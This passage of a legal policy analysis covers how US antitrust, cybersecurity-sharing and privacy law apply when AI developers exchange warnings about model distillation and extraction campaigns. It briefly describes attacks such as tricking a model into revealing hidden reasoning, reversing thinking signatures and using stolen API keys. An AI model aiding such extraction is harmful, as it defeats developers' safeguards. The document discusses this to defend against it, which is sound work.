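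Northwest also applies to membership of the exchange. If the Forum's warnings became essential to competing, a developer that couldn't get them might argue that its rivals were shutting it out. Giving non-members access on fair terms would weaken that argument.

Antitrust law makes it easier for a developer to cooperate with the cloud companies that host its model than with rival developers. The developer supplies a product that the cloud company distributes, and courts are generally much more lenient about agreements between a supplier and a distributor than between rivals. OpenAI could write into its contract with a cloud company that the host must cut off customers who distill OpenAI's models. People running extraction campaigns move most easily between companies that offer the same model, so these agreements may be the most useful as well as the least risky under antitrust law. The host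 would still have to keep its dealings with OpenAI separate from decisions about its own competing models.

### The 2014 statement and the CyberPoint letter

In the early 2010s, companies were also nervous about sharing evidence of hacking. The two federal antitrust agencies, DOJ and the FTC, responded on April 10, 2014 with their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. They wrote that antitrust is not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Baer, who then headed DOJ's Antitrust Division, told reporters that such sharing was "an antitrust no-brainer".

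The agencies said they would apply the rule of reason, considering the purpose of the exchange, the nature of the information and the likely effect on competition. They saw little antitrust concern in sharing threat information, because companies share it to protect their networks, it is usually very technical, and it is unlikely to help anyone raise prices. Their examples included file hashes, malicious web addresses, the email addresses that attacks come from, and the IP addresses behind denial-of-service attacks.

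The agencies made an exception for competitively sensitive information, such as recent, current or future prices, costs, output levels and business plans. They also warned that companies could not use an exchange as a cover for fixing prices or dividing markets. A footnote more relevant to extraction cites DOJ's 1998 approval of a plan for manufacturers to share fixes for the Year 2000 computer bug. In that approval, the department warned that it would be concerned if the companies agreed not to deal with certain suppliers. So even when DOJ approved of sharing information, it treated a joint refusal to deal as a separate matter.

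A company can also describe a plan to DOJ and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. In 2000 the department cleared a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute, an energy research body, for companies to exchange real-time information about cyberattacks. The institute had ruled out any discussion of prices, purchasing or future products.

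On October 2, 2014, the department cleared a similar plan by a security company, CyberPoint. DOJ's *Department of Justice Will Not Challenge Proposed Cyber Intelligence Data-Sharing Platform* describes a service, TruSTAR, where members could submit anonymous reports on attackers, targets and remedies and discuss them with one another. Every member first had to agree not to share competitively sensitive information. National Law Review's *DOJ Will Not Challenge Cyber Security Data Sharing Platform* (2014) lists prices, costs, output and capacity among the information the department treated as sensitive. The department concluded that the service was unlikely to help companies coordinate prices, but reserved the right to sue if it harmed competition.

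Distillation fits the 2014 statement imperfectly. The statement's definition of a threat included unauthorised access to a system, which describes an account opened under a false name fairly well. But the agencies were thinking of intruders, and didn't consider an attacker who is also a paying customer or who competes with the companies sharing the warnings.

### Seven cases, from safe to risky

No court or agency appears to have ruled on what AI developers may share about extraction. The ratings below apply the precedents and the 2014 statement to the three-provider example.

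| What A does | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describes the extraction method to B and C | Very low | Technical, and identifies no customer |
| Sends the network addresses of hostile accounts | Very low | The 2014 statement uses network addresses as an example |
| Sends hashes of the payment cards behind those accounts | Low | Reveals a match but no price or volume |
| Names a customer and gives its usage | Moderate to high | Usage is close to the information in Container |
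| Contributes to a shared blocklist | Low to high | Depends on whether members have to act on it |
| Agrees with B and C to ban the accounts | High | A group boycott, though a defensible one |
| Agrees with B and C on prices or access rules | Very high | Price fixing is illegal per se, and so may be limits on output |

Developers can safely share a description of an extraction method as long as it stays technical. A developer should not add that it will fix the weakness in a model due out in March, because that tells competitors its plans. The Electric Power Research Institute's ban on discussing future products is a good rule to copy.

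Whether antitrust law allows sharing the hashed card is a little less certain, but only because official guidance doesn't mention payment details. Sharing it looks harmless to competition, because B learns almost nothing unless one of its own accounts uses the same card, in which case it learns that this customer has also raised concerns at A. The serious difficulties with sharing payment details come from privacy law.

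Naming a customer is different, and sharing its usage figures makes the problem worse. Suppose a software company spends $500,000 a month with B and threatens to move to A unless B gives it a 20 percent discount. A, suspecting distillation, tells B that the company sent it only 2,000 requests last month. B can now guess that the company has barely tested A's model and isn't ready to move, so it refuses the discount. The customer loses a discount worth $100,000 a month because A shared a figure that B didn't need. A could have left out the number and written that the account's usage was out of proportion to its subscription, which is the warning sign the US agencies recommend.

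Rivals don't break antitrust law merely by naming customers to each other. Businesses have long told one another which customers don't pay their bills. In *Burtch v. Milberg Factors* (2011), a bankrupt clothing retailer's trustee sued finance companies that had discussed the retailer's credit with one another while it was struggling. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because the trustee hadn't plausibly alleged that the companies had agreed to act together. Without such an agreement, each company was free to use the information as it chose.

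The risk of a shared blocklist also depends on whether members remain free to decide for themselves whom to block. If the list records which accounts A suspects and why, and B and C check their own records before acting, it works much like a credit report. If members promise to block everyone on it, the list is a joint ban. A rule that members must search their records within a set time and report back would be low-risk, because it wouldn't require them to refuse anyone.

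Courts can also infer an agreement from behaviour, so members have to consider how their actions look. Suppose A sends a warning on Monday and all three providers ban the same customer on Tuesday. Parallel behaviour alone isn't enough to prove an agreement, and each provider has its own reason to ban a distiller. But a plaintiff would point to the warning and ask what else the providers had told each other. B's best protection is a short record of its own search, showing what it found and why it decided to act.

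Timing is the hardest question. If B promises A to wait a day before banning anyone, so that C can finish searching, the two rivals have agreed on when to refuse customers. Antitrust lawyers would ask whether the promise is an ancillary restraint, meaning a limited restriction that a legitimate collaboration reasonably needs. A one-day delay tied to C's search seems a good candidate. A could make the promise safer by applying the delay only to bans based on A's evidence, leaving B free to ban anyone it catches by itself. That looks more like a confidentiality condition than an agreement about customers.

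If A, B and C agreed to add the same surcharge for long answers to make distillation more expensive, honest customers would pay it too, and a court wouldn't accept the security purpose as a defense. The law is less clear on common access rules, such as an agreement to hide their models' reasoning, require identity documents, or withhold their best models from the public for six months. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that courts could treat joint limits on releasing a model as a restriction of output, which may be illegal per se. The risk would be far lower if a standards body openly wrote a standard for checking identity and each provider decided for itself whether and how to adopt it.

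### The withdrawn guidelines

There is less general guidance on working with competitors than there was in 2014. In 2000, the agencies issued guidelines on collaborations among competitors, which included "safety zones" for arrangements they would not normally challenge. They withdrew the guidelines on December 11, 2024. Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reports that the FTC's vote was 3–2.

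In *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors*, the agencies said the guidelines ignored 24 years of court decisions, didn't address technologies such as AI, and risked creating safe harbors with no basis in the statutes. They told companies to consult the statutes and case law instead. But in a footnote, they said the 2014 cybersecurity statement still stood and repeated that properly designed sharing of threat information should not raise antitrust concerns.

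The agencies had already withdrawn a set of health care policy statements in 2023, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). Lawyers in many industries had modeled information exchanges on one of these, Statement 6. It protected surveys of prices and wages if an independent party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and each statistic included data from at least five providers, none contributing more than 25 percent of it.

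Restoring these conditions wouldn't help against extraction. A three-month-old list of accounts is worthless, statistics can't identify who is running a campaign, and Anthropic alone might supply far more than 25 percent of the evidence. Developers need guidance that protects specific kinds of information and specific uses of it, as the 2014 statement does.

### The 2026 inquiry

The agencies began work on a replacement on February 23, 2026. In DOJ's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment*, they asked which topics and new technologies needed guidance, and gave information and data sharing as an example. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the withdrawal, said it had "left millions of businesses in the dark".

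Several comments asked for antitrust protection for AI security. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, wanted a safe harbor covering both AI security and AI safety. It argued that the 2014 statement deals with technical details such as threat signatures and network addresses but doesn't adequately cover jailbreaks and other flaws in models. That seems too pessimistic about jailbreaks, since the statement's reasoning about technical information easily applies to them. The group's case for an update is stronger, because lawyers feel safer relying on an example than on an analogy.

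The institute also quoted a proposal by Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, on what a safe harbor should leave out. His list includes naked agreements on prices, output or customers, restrictions unrelated to the collaboration's purpose, rules that exclude others without a technical or investment reason, and exchanges of sensitive information that the collaboration doesn't need. His proposal would protect A's prompt pattern but not the 2,000-request figure.

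a16z (2026), a venture capital firm, argued that unclear rules are hardest on small companies, which may abandon a lawful project because they can't afford an investigation. The point applies to small AI developers outside the Forum.

The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia opposed this kind of certainty. *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, summarises their joint comment. They want courts to examine each exchange as a whole, and they reject automatic protection for data that are old or averaged, pass through an intermediary, or come from many sellers. They also oppose exceptions for particular industries. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, signed the comment, as did New York.

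Their position has some merit. Todd shows that an exchange can do harm even when it goes through an intermediary, and companies may look for ways around a fixed rule. But case-by-case judgement comes after the information has been shared, while a provider has to decide within hours whether to send a warning. The attorneys general can also enforce antitrust law themselves, so a promise by DOJ and the FTC would not bind them.

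Antitrust lawyers are divided along similar lines. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), a July survey of experts including former antitrust officials, found that several wanted safe harbors restored. One of them thought the case law on information sharing was less clear than the agencies had implied when they withdrew their guidance, and had since become even less clear.

The antitrust agencies do not appear to have published new guidelines yet. According to Just Security, they had issued nothing on AI security by August. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on November 17, most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption for cooperation on AI safety, but many wanted guidance, which they discussed as still to come.

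### Whether legal fear is what blocks sharing

Some direct evidence supports the claim that fear of antitrust law holds back useful cooperation. Meserole testified that the Forum's members had not discussed how to counter distillation. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often privately cite their companies' lawyers as a central reason for limited cooperation. Felstead suggests that the same fear may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only publicly released models when they evaluated each other's systems in 2025. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that the harm is hard to see because it consists of collaborations that never happen.

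That also makes the claim hard to test. A company that doesn't want to help its rivals can say that its lawyers won't allow it, and an outsider couldn't tell whether that was true. The people making the case also have a stake in the outcome. Just Security's article comes from members of the Law Reform Institute, which advised on the Collaboration bill. The bill would extend the antitrust protection that Congress gave to cybersecurity sharing in 2015. Developers would gain from broader permission to cooperate whether or not they need it.

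The Forum's history is evidence against the stronger versions of the claim. Its members signed their sharing agreement less than four months after the agencies withdrew the general guidelines, and some later used it against distillation. The 2014 statement was in force throughout. Legal uncertainty evidently didn't stop these companies from exchanging indicators, although it may have slowed them and limited what they shared.

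Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room to work together than the debate suggests. This is very likely right for the top three rows of the table, but much less convincing for joint bans, where even a lawyer who expected to win would hesitate. Fear of antitrust liability is therefore a good explanation for the lack of any discussion about countering distillation, but it does little to excuse a provider that keeps a useful prompt pattern to itself.

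The political climate has since made lawyers' jobs harder. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could agree to slow AI development. FTC chair Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). A private suit followed within a week, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). In October the Trump administration called the developers' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

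None of this was about sharing evidence of extraction. But the plaintiffs in a suit like that can demand the companies' messages to one another, and a threat exchange produces many messages between the people whose communications they would want to see. Members have good reason to keep release dates and the pace of research out of its channels.

Developers could reduce the uncertainty without waiting for Congress by asking DOJ for a business review letter. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, has urged companies to seek regulators' guidance before they collaborate, and some of the Chamber's experts also suggested a letter. Just Security objects that the process often takes months, too slow for an urgent threat. But one letter can cover many warnings. CyberPoint's covered a whole service, and the Forum could likewise ask once about its rules on what members may send, whether they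 may name a customer, and whether one may ask another to wait a day. The Trump administration promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation, so a request limited to these points would have a better chance than one about slowing AI down.

A letter would state only DOJ's present intentions. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still bring cases, and an honest business that lost its accounts with three providers in a week would have a strong motive to sue. Only legislation could protect the companies against that suit.

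## Laws that protect sharing, and the bill to extend them

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) permits companies to share evidence of ordinary hacking, exempts that sharing from antitrust law and requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over it. As of early December 2026, the Act is due to expire on December 11. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (the Collaboration bill), which members of both parties introduced in July, would add an antitrust exemption for AI security. Neither covers every extraction campaign, and they differ most on whether rival companies may act together on what they learn.

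### What the 2015 Act protects

The Act protects two kinds of information, "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". According to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), in the official compilation of federal statutes, an indicator is information necessary to describe or identify things such as:

- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- a vulnerability, including odd activity that appears to reveal one
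- a method of reaching or using a computer system remotely without authorisation
- the harm from an incident, including what information the attacker took
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it

A defensive measure is something applied to a system to detect, prevent or mitigate a known or suspected threat. In the three-provider example, A's description of the suspicious instruction could be an indicator, and a software rule that searches for it could be a defensive measure.

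*Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, in the U.S. Code, lets a company share indicators and defensive measures with other companies or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The same part of the Act contains the antitrust exemption, which also covers help with preventing, investigating or mitigating a threat. The sender must first remove some personal information, a duty covered in the next section.

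Federal law requires recipients to obey any lawful restriction the sender places on an indicator. Without this rule, the sender would have to rely on trust or a contract. If developer A sends developer B an extraction method marked for detection only and B uses it to distill A's model, B breaks the Forum's agreement and, if the method counts as an indicator, federal law as well.

The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* shields companies from lawsuits over monitoring their own systems and over sharing or receiving indicators. It doesn't cover how a company acts on those indicators, so if a company bans a customer because of another company's warning, the customer can still sue for breach of contract. The Act also creates no duty to share or to act on a warning, so companies can take information without giving any.

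### Whether extraction counts as a cybersecurity threat

Sharing must serve a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting a system or the information on it from a cybersecurity threat or a vulnerability. A threat is an action that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or its information.

Campaigns to extract hidden reasoning fit this well because the developer keeps the reasoning confidential and the operator uses a trick to get it. The method Moonshot used to turn Claude's "thinking signatures" back into full text both defeats a security control and exposes a vulnerability. Stolen API keys fit too, since the thief uses an account without its owner's permission.

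Ordinary answers are much harder to fit in. The provider sends them to anyone who pays, so no secret leaks and the system keeps working. A provider could argue that a false name defeats the controls that keep out banned users, and that an indicator can describe unauthorised remote use. A customer's lawyer would reply that buying answers under a false name cheats the seller but doesn't harm the seller's computers.

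Congress also excluded conduct that "solely" breaks the terms of service or the licence of a consumer product. The exclusion would not cover a campaign that also used stolen cards, forged identities or attempts to extract hidden reasoning. It also applies only to consumer products, and most large-scale access to models runs under business contracts. But US agencies found that Chinese companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. If the buyers use real names and their own cards, they may have only breached consumer terms.

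Escaping the exclusion isn't enough, because the conduct still has to meet the main definition. The ratings below are interpretations of the Act's wording.

| Conduct | Harm to a system or its information | Does the consumer exclusion apply? | Covered by the 2015 Act? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tricking a model into revealing hidden reasoning | Clear | No | Very likely |
| Using stolen API keys | Clear | No | Very likely |
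| Collecting ordinary answers through paid accounts under false names | Arguable | Probably not | Uncertain |
| Sharing honestly bought consumer subscriptions | Weak | Probably | Probably not |
| Training a rival model openly as a business customer | Weak | No | Probably not |

Most of the traffic in the 2026 disclosures probably belongs in the first three rows, but a provider often can't tell which row applies when it first notices a campaign. So A might do better to send B a detection rule than a bare list of accounts, because a defensive measure may address a threat that A only suspects.

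*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary from the office of Sen. Adam Schiff, one of the bill's sponsors, states that AI threat-sharing has no protection equivalent to that for cyber threats. This is an overstatement, at least for hidden reasoning and stolen keys. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance was more careful in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), saying he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, but that the law would "absolutely" benefit from definitions covering distillation attacks.

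### Boycotts and customer lists

The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* section limits the antitrust exemption. Nothing in the Act permits companies to fix prices, divide up markets, monopolise, boycott, or exchange prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition. Conduct on this list isn't automatically illegal, but it loses the exemption and the ordinary antitrust rules apply.

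The reference to customer lists is awkward because an extraction operator is technically a customer. If A sends B the email addresses of its 600 hostile accounts, it has sent a customer list. The phrase appears beside prices and competitive plans, so Congress probably meant lists that help a company win business, and a court would probably treat a list of suspected fraudsters differently. A can avoid the question by sending the instruction and letting B search its own records.

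The boycott clause is a bigger obstacle. The Act allows A to tell B and C about the accounts and help them investigate, but it does not protect an agreement among all three to ban the accounts.

The Act also does not override contracts. Amazon has promised cloud customers that it won't share their prompts with a model's developer, and the Act does not release it from that promise. Cloud companies would have to change their contracts to share prompts with developers.

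### Reports to the government

A company that reports to the government is protected from lawsuits over the report only if it uses the Department of Homeland Security's process, with a few exceptions, such as follow-up messages about an indicator it has already shared. The U.S. Code lets the president choose an additional agency to receive reports, but not the Defense Department or the NSA, which is part of it. This fits poorly with the president's June 2026 order for the NSA to form partnerships with AI companies. A developer may send indicators directly to the NSA, but if a customer sued over that report, the court would not automatically dismiss the case.

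Indicators sent through the department's automated process also go to other agencies. The U.S. Code lists the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Developers who hesitate to report to the Commerce Department should therefore expect it to receive what they submit to CISA through that process.

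Agencies may not use an indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action against them. This protection covers only lawful activities, so a developer that had broken export rules by serving a banned reseller could not count on it.

The Act partly answers Meserole's question to agencies about when they might have to disclose what companies tell them. Indicators are exempt from public-records requests, and sharing them doesn't waive trade secret protection. Agencies may use them to investigate a specific threat of serious economic harm, or crimes involving identity theft, computer fraud, espionage and trade secrets. Wire fraud, which probably best describes paying for answers under a false name, isn't listed. Prosecutors would have to rely on the economic harm clause or find another offence.

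The Act doesn't protect reports to allied governments, because foreign powers are not permitted recipients. If A sent payment evidence directly to police in a country where a reseller operates, ordinary law would apply.

### Renewed a few months at a time

Congress gave the 2015 Act a ten-year life, and since it ran out has renewed the Act only in short steps.

| Dates | Status of the 2015 Act |
| --- | --- |
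| December 18, 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 11, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force |
| January 31 to February 2, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force, with protection backdated to September 30, 2025 |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force |

The November renewal was part of a government funding bill (Perkins Coie, *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015*, 2025). The February law backdated the protection (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). Another funding measure then moved the end date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Congress does not appear to have extended it further.

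If the Act lapses on that date, information that companies shared earlier remains protected. New sharing would not become illegal, but companies would have to rely on ordinary law, including the antitrust agencies' 2014 statement. In February, Congress retroactively protected companies that had kept sharing during an earlier lapse, but they could not have known in advance that it would.

Accounts differ on how much the 2025 lapse reduced sharing. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs said that some organisations stopped sharing entirely (Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*). Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change, although the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting. Both could be right, since the alliance's members already had contracts and habits that a newcomer lacks. The Forum's members seem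 to be somewhere in between, since they signed their agreement while the Act was secure but began sharing information about distillation less than six months before the Act was due to expire.

The obstacle to a longer renewal is a dispute over government pressure about social media posts. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wants any long extension to ban such pressure. His complaint is mainly about the agency CISA, which shares its initials with the 2015 Act. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of conflating the two. The equivalent House committee voted unanimously for an extension through 2035.

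Supporters have turned to the defense bill, which Congress passes every year. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups asked for a ten-year renewal on November 1. Only the House version of the defense bill contains one. Paul could stop chairing the committee in January, so a longer renewal may have a better chance in 2027.

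### What the Collaboration bill would allow

The Collaboration bill has no expiry date. Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) lead it in the Senate, and Bob Latta (Republican) and George Whitesides (Democrat) lead it in the House. The House version, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), lists seven more members in support and went to the Judiciary Committee. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill since.

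The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information or assistance about a covered AI security risk. They could also, after notifying the Justice Department, agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI to reduce such a risk.

A covered risk is the potential for any of six events. "Covered nation" is an existing legal term for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

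| Covered risk | Connection to extraction |
| --- | --- |
| A covered nation, or an entity it owns, controls or directs, steals, distills, develops or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security | Direct, if the government is behind the campaign |
| AI substantially helps someone develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons | A distilled model could keep its teacher's hacking skill without its safeguards |
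| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health | Indirect |
| AI becomes substantially harder for the people responsible to monitor, control or shut down | Little |
| AI improves itself, or helps other AI improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of the harms above | Little |
| AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates one of these risks, or that benefits a covered nation or an entity it owns, controls or directs | Direct |

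The last risk is probably the most useful to developers, because the bill's definition of unauthorised access includes "systematic querying or automated extraction designed to distill" a model's abilities. That wording avoids the 2015 Act's difficulty with ordinary answers. If the access benefits a covered nation, companies don't have to show a significant threat to national security.

Under the bill, developers do have to connect the campaign to a government or to one of the other dangers it covers. DeepSeek and Moonshot are private companies, and the September advisory claimed only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is much weaker than claiming ownership, control or direction. Developers could argue instead that a distilled model would help attackers build cyber weapons. This argument is strong for Zhipu's campaign, which collected solutions to security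 problems, but weak for DeepSeek's attempt to collect inoffensive answers about politics. The bill would probably not cover a European start-up's campaign to copy a model's writing style.

A provider rarely knows who is behind a campaign when it sends a warning. The bill allows for this reasonably well, because the permitted purposes include identifying and investigating a risk. A could share the instruction to find out whether a covered nation was involved.

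### What a company would have to prove

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company accused of breaking antitrust law has to prove that it applies. The company must show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk.

The bill's exclusive-purpose condition allows other purposes if they account for no more than an insubstantial part of the action. The condition is still hard for developers to meet, because a student model threatens their sales as well as public safety. A message in which A's sales director welcomed the chance to hurt a cheap competitor could badly damage A's case in court. Engineers who share technical evidence for security reasons would meet the condition more easily, particularly since the sender of a warning usually gains less from it than the recipients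 do.

Recipients must also use the information only for a covered security purpose and have reasonable internal controls that limit other uses. If B passed A's warning to its sales team, B would lose the exemption. A would keep its own, because the condition applies to the company receiving the information.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop conduct that breaks antitrust law. The exemption wouldn't block the order if the companies failed to prove their case, or if the Attorney General showed that their actions would probably increase AI security risks overall. For example, if A, B and C agreed to keep a weakness secret while operators were already using it against a fourth developer, good intentions wouldn't protect that agreement from an injunction.

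The bill protects companies less than the 2015 Act does. It doesn't require courts to dismiss suits promptly, so a company might have to hand over its internal messages and go to trial before the defence succeeds. It covers only antitrust claims, not privacy or contract claims. It also lacks the 2015 Act's clause overriding state laws. It exempts companies from state antitrust law only where that law is consistent with federal law, so California or New York could argue that a stricter state rule still applies.

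### One shared blocklist under both laws

Suppose providers A, B and C share a list of suspected accounts. Each entry contains a hashed email address, a hashed payment card, the suspicious instruction and the reason for suspicion. If the list is advisory, each provider searches its own records and decides for itself what to do. If it is binding, all three must ban every listed account within 24 hours.

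| Question | 2015 Act | Collaboration bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the entries qualify? | Very likely if the operator sought hidden reasoning or used stolen keys, and uncertain for ordinary answers | Yes, if the companies can show a link to a covered risk |
| Could the list count as a forbidden customer list? | Possibly, though a list of suspects is probably acceptable | The bill doesn't mention customer lists |
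| Does the exemption cover the advisory version? | Yes | Yes, for recipients with internal controls |
| Does it cover the binding version? | No, because it is a boycott | Possibly, with advance notice |
| What happens to an antitrust suit over the sharing? | The court must dismiss it promptly | The companies must prove their defence |
| What happens to a privacy suit over the sharing? | The court must dismiss it promptly | The suit goes ahead |

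Whether the Collaboration bill would protect a binding agreement to cut off suspected distillers depends on how its two exemptions fit together. The bill denies protection to boycotts, but only in the exemption for exchanges of information and assistance. The separate exemption for agreements covers "limiting" the use of AI, and such an agreement limits who can use it. The companies could therefore argue that a boycott they reported in advance is legal. The sponsors evidently didn't intend this, since the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff lists boycotts among the things that stay illegal. A court might adopt the sponsors' view, so a cautious lawyer wouldn't rely on the argument.

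The sponsors' summary also says that companies must notify the Justice Department before "any coordinated action", but the bill itself requires notice only for agreements to delay or limit AI. A could warn B at any time without notifying the department. The binding list would require a written notice specifying the risk and the scope of the restriction. One notice might cover a standing arrangement, but the bill doesn't specify whether the companies would have to send another each time they added a group of accounts.

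Suppose the list includes an honest software firm whose API key was stolen. All three providers ban the firm, and it loses $1 million in business. It sues under antitrust law, which would let it collect $3 million.

If the list was advisory and the 2015 Act applied, the court would dismiss the claim about sharing. The firm would then have to show that the providers also agreed to ban it. Under the Collaboration bill, the providers would have to produce evidence of their purpose, probably including messages about the firm. If the list was binding, they would have no exemption under the 2015 Act and an untested one under the bill. Either way, the firm could still sue each provider for breach of contract, and its best argument would be that nobody checked for a stolen key before banning the firm.

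A provider could rely on both the 2015 Act and the bill, so the bill would help most with campaigns that collect ordinary answers, where the Act is weakest. Congress could instead add distillation to the Act's definitions, as Daniel suggests. That would give companies the stronger protection from lawsuits, but it would leave joint bans unprotected and tie AI sharing to a law that Congress repeatedly lets approach expiration.

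### The defense bill and the October proposal

Supporters of the AI exemption also tried to add it to the annual defense bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on September 17 that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year. Gold's wording suggests that negotiators later dropped it. The exemption has not become law.

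The bipartisan October proposal for federal guidance on distillation attacks would also bring industry together on cyber defence, according to Johnson. One sponsor argued that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American AI companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. Such guidance could make an antitrust exemption easier to use, because a company that followed a federal checklist before sharing threat information would have better evidence that it acted in good faith for a security purpose.

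### Why a bill about distillation became part of the slowdown dispute

The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff presents the bill mainly as a response to Chinese distillation. The bill's supporters include Google, the Software Information Industry Association, Health-ISAC and the Law Reform Institute. They argue that developers notice attacks first but hesitate to work with competitors because the law is unclear. The Forum's record supports their argument about joint countermeasures but not about exchanging indicators.

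The exemption for agreements goes well beyond distillation. Developers could use it to agree to postpone training a more powerful model if they believed the model might escape control or improve itself dangerously. They would have to notify the Justice Department, but they wouldn't need its approval or have to wait for a reply. The Attorney General would have to go to court to stop them.

Two months after the bill was introduced, Anthropic's chief executive called for an exemption that would let rivals agree to slow down. The FTC's chair and the Trump administration reacted with hostility, and the sharing of threat information became part of the dispute. In its "moat-digging" remark, the administration implied that the leading companies wanted protection from competitors. Even if Congress passed the bill, it probably wouldn't help the four developers that consumers sued in September over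 an alleged slowdown agreement, because it has no clause applying it to past conduct.

The "moat" objection is much stronger against a joint delay than against sharing indicators. Customers don't pay more because one developer told another about a fraudulent account. But if the four largest developers stopped training new models for six months, their customers would wait longer for better products, and each company could save money without losing ground to the other three.

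The bill's exclusive purpose rule partly addresses this objection. The more a delay helped the companies commercially, the harder it would be for them to prove that safety was essentially their only reason for it. That makes the exemption a risky basis for a slowdown, so critics may be overestimating how much it would allow. But a court would rule on the companies' reasons long after the delay, so the Justice Department would have to act quickly to prevent any harm to competition.

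Supporters of a slowdown can reply that a developer that pauses alone may lose customers to a less careful rival, and that antitrust law makes it risky to ask the rival to pause too. Whether that justifies an exemption depends on how dangerous the next models are, which is a much larger question than whether one developer may warn another about a prompt.

Congress could separate the two questions by passing only the exemption for information and assistance. That would remove the main reason for suspicion, but also the only part of the bill that might permit joint bans. Congress could replace that part with a narrower provision that lets companies agree to cut off accounts each has independently linked to an extraction campaign, and to coordinate the timing. One provider could then ask another to delay its bans by a day until a third was ready, without anyone having to decide whether AI development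 should slow down.

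## Privacy law and ways to match customer records without revealing them

An antitrust exemption wouldn't stop customers from suing a provider for passing on their personal details. In the United States, the law most likely to apply is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which limits what communication and computing services may disclose about their users. Courts haven't settled whether it covers AI models. European law sets further limits for customers in Europe. Providers can avoid part of the problem by using cryptography to compare two customer lists and reveal only the entries they have in common.

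### Who may receive prompts and customer records

The Stored Communications Act protects the contents of a communication more strictly than records about the customer who sent it. Under the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, it also matters whether the recipient is a government body. If the Act covers AI models, the rules for provider A in the three-provider example are roughly these:

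| What A shares | With provider B | With the FBI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contents, such as prompts and answers | Only under an exception | Only under an exception |
| Records of a particular customer, such as a name, payment card or network address | Allowed | Only under an exception |
| Totals that reveal nothing about any one customer | Allowed | Allowed, in the Justice Department's view |

A provider covered by the Stored Communications Act can give a rival the card number behind a hostile account, but needs an exception to volunteer it to the FBI. Congress was mainly worried about government access to customer records. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1976 that the Constitution didn't protect a customer's bank records, and records held by other companies seemed equally exposed.

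The Department of Justice's *Sharing Cyberthreat Information Under 18 USC § 2702(a)(3)* (2014) gives examples of what a provider may tell the government. The provider may report an unusual surge in some type of traffic, but not the total traffic to or from one customer's fixed network address. A provider that breaks the rule can't be prosecuted under the Stored Communications Act, but its customers can sue it.

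A provider may disclose prompts or records with the customer's consent, when a warrant compels it, or when disclosure is "necessarily incident" to protecting its own rights or property. Provider A's report to the FBI about people defrauding it fits the last exception quite well. A warning to provider B fits less well because it mainly protects B. A could argue that it needs B's findings to catch the operators it has missed, and this argument is more convincing if B has agreed to report back.

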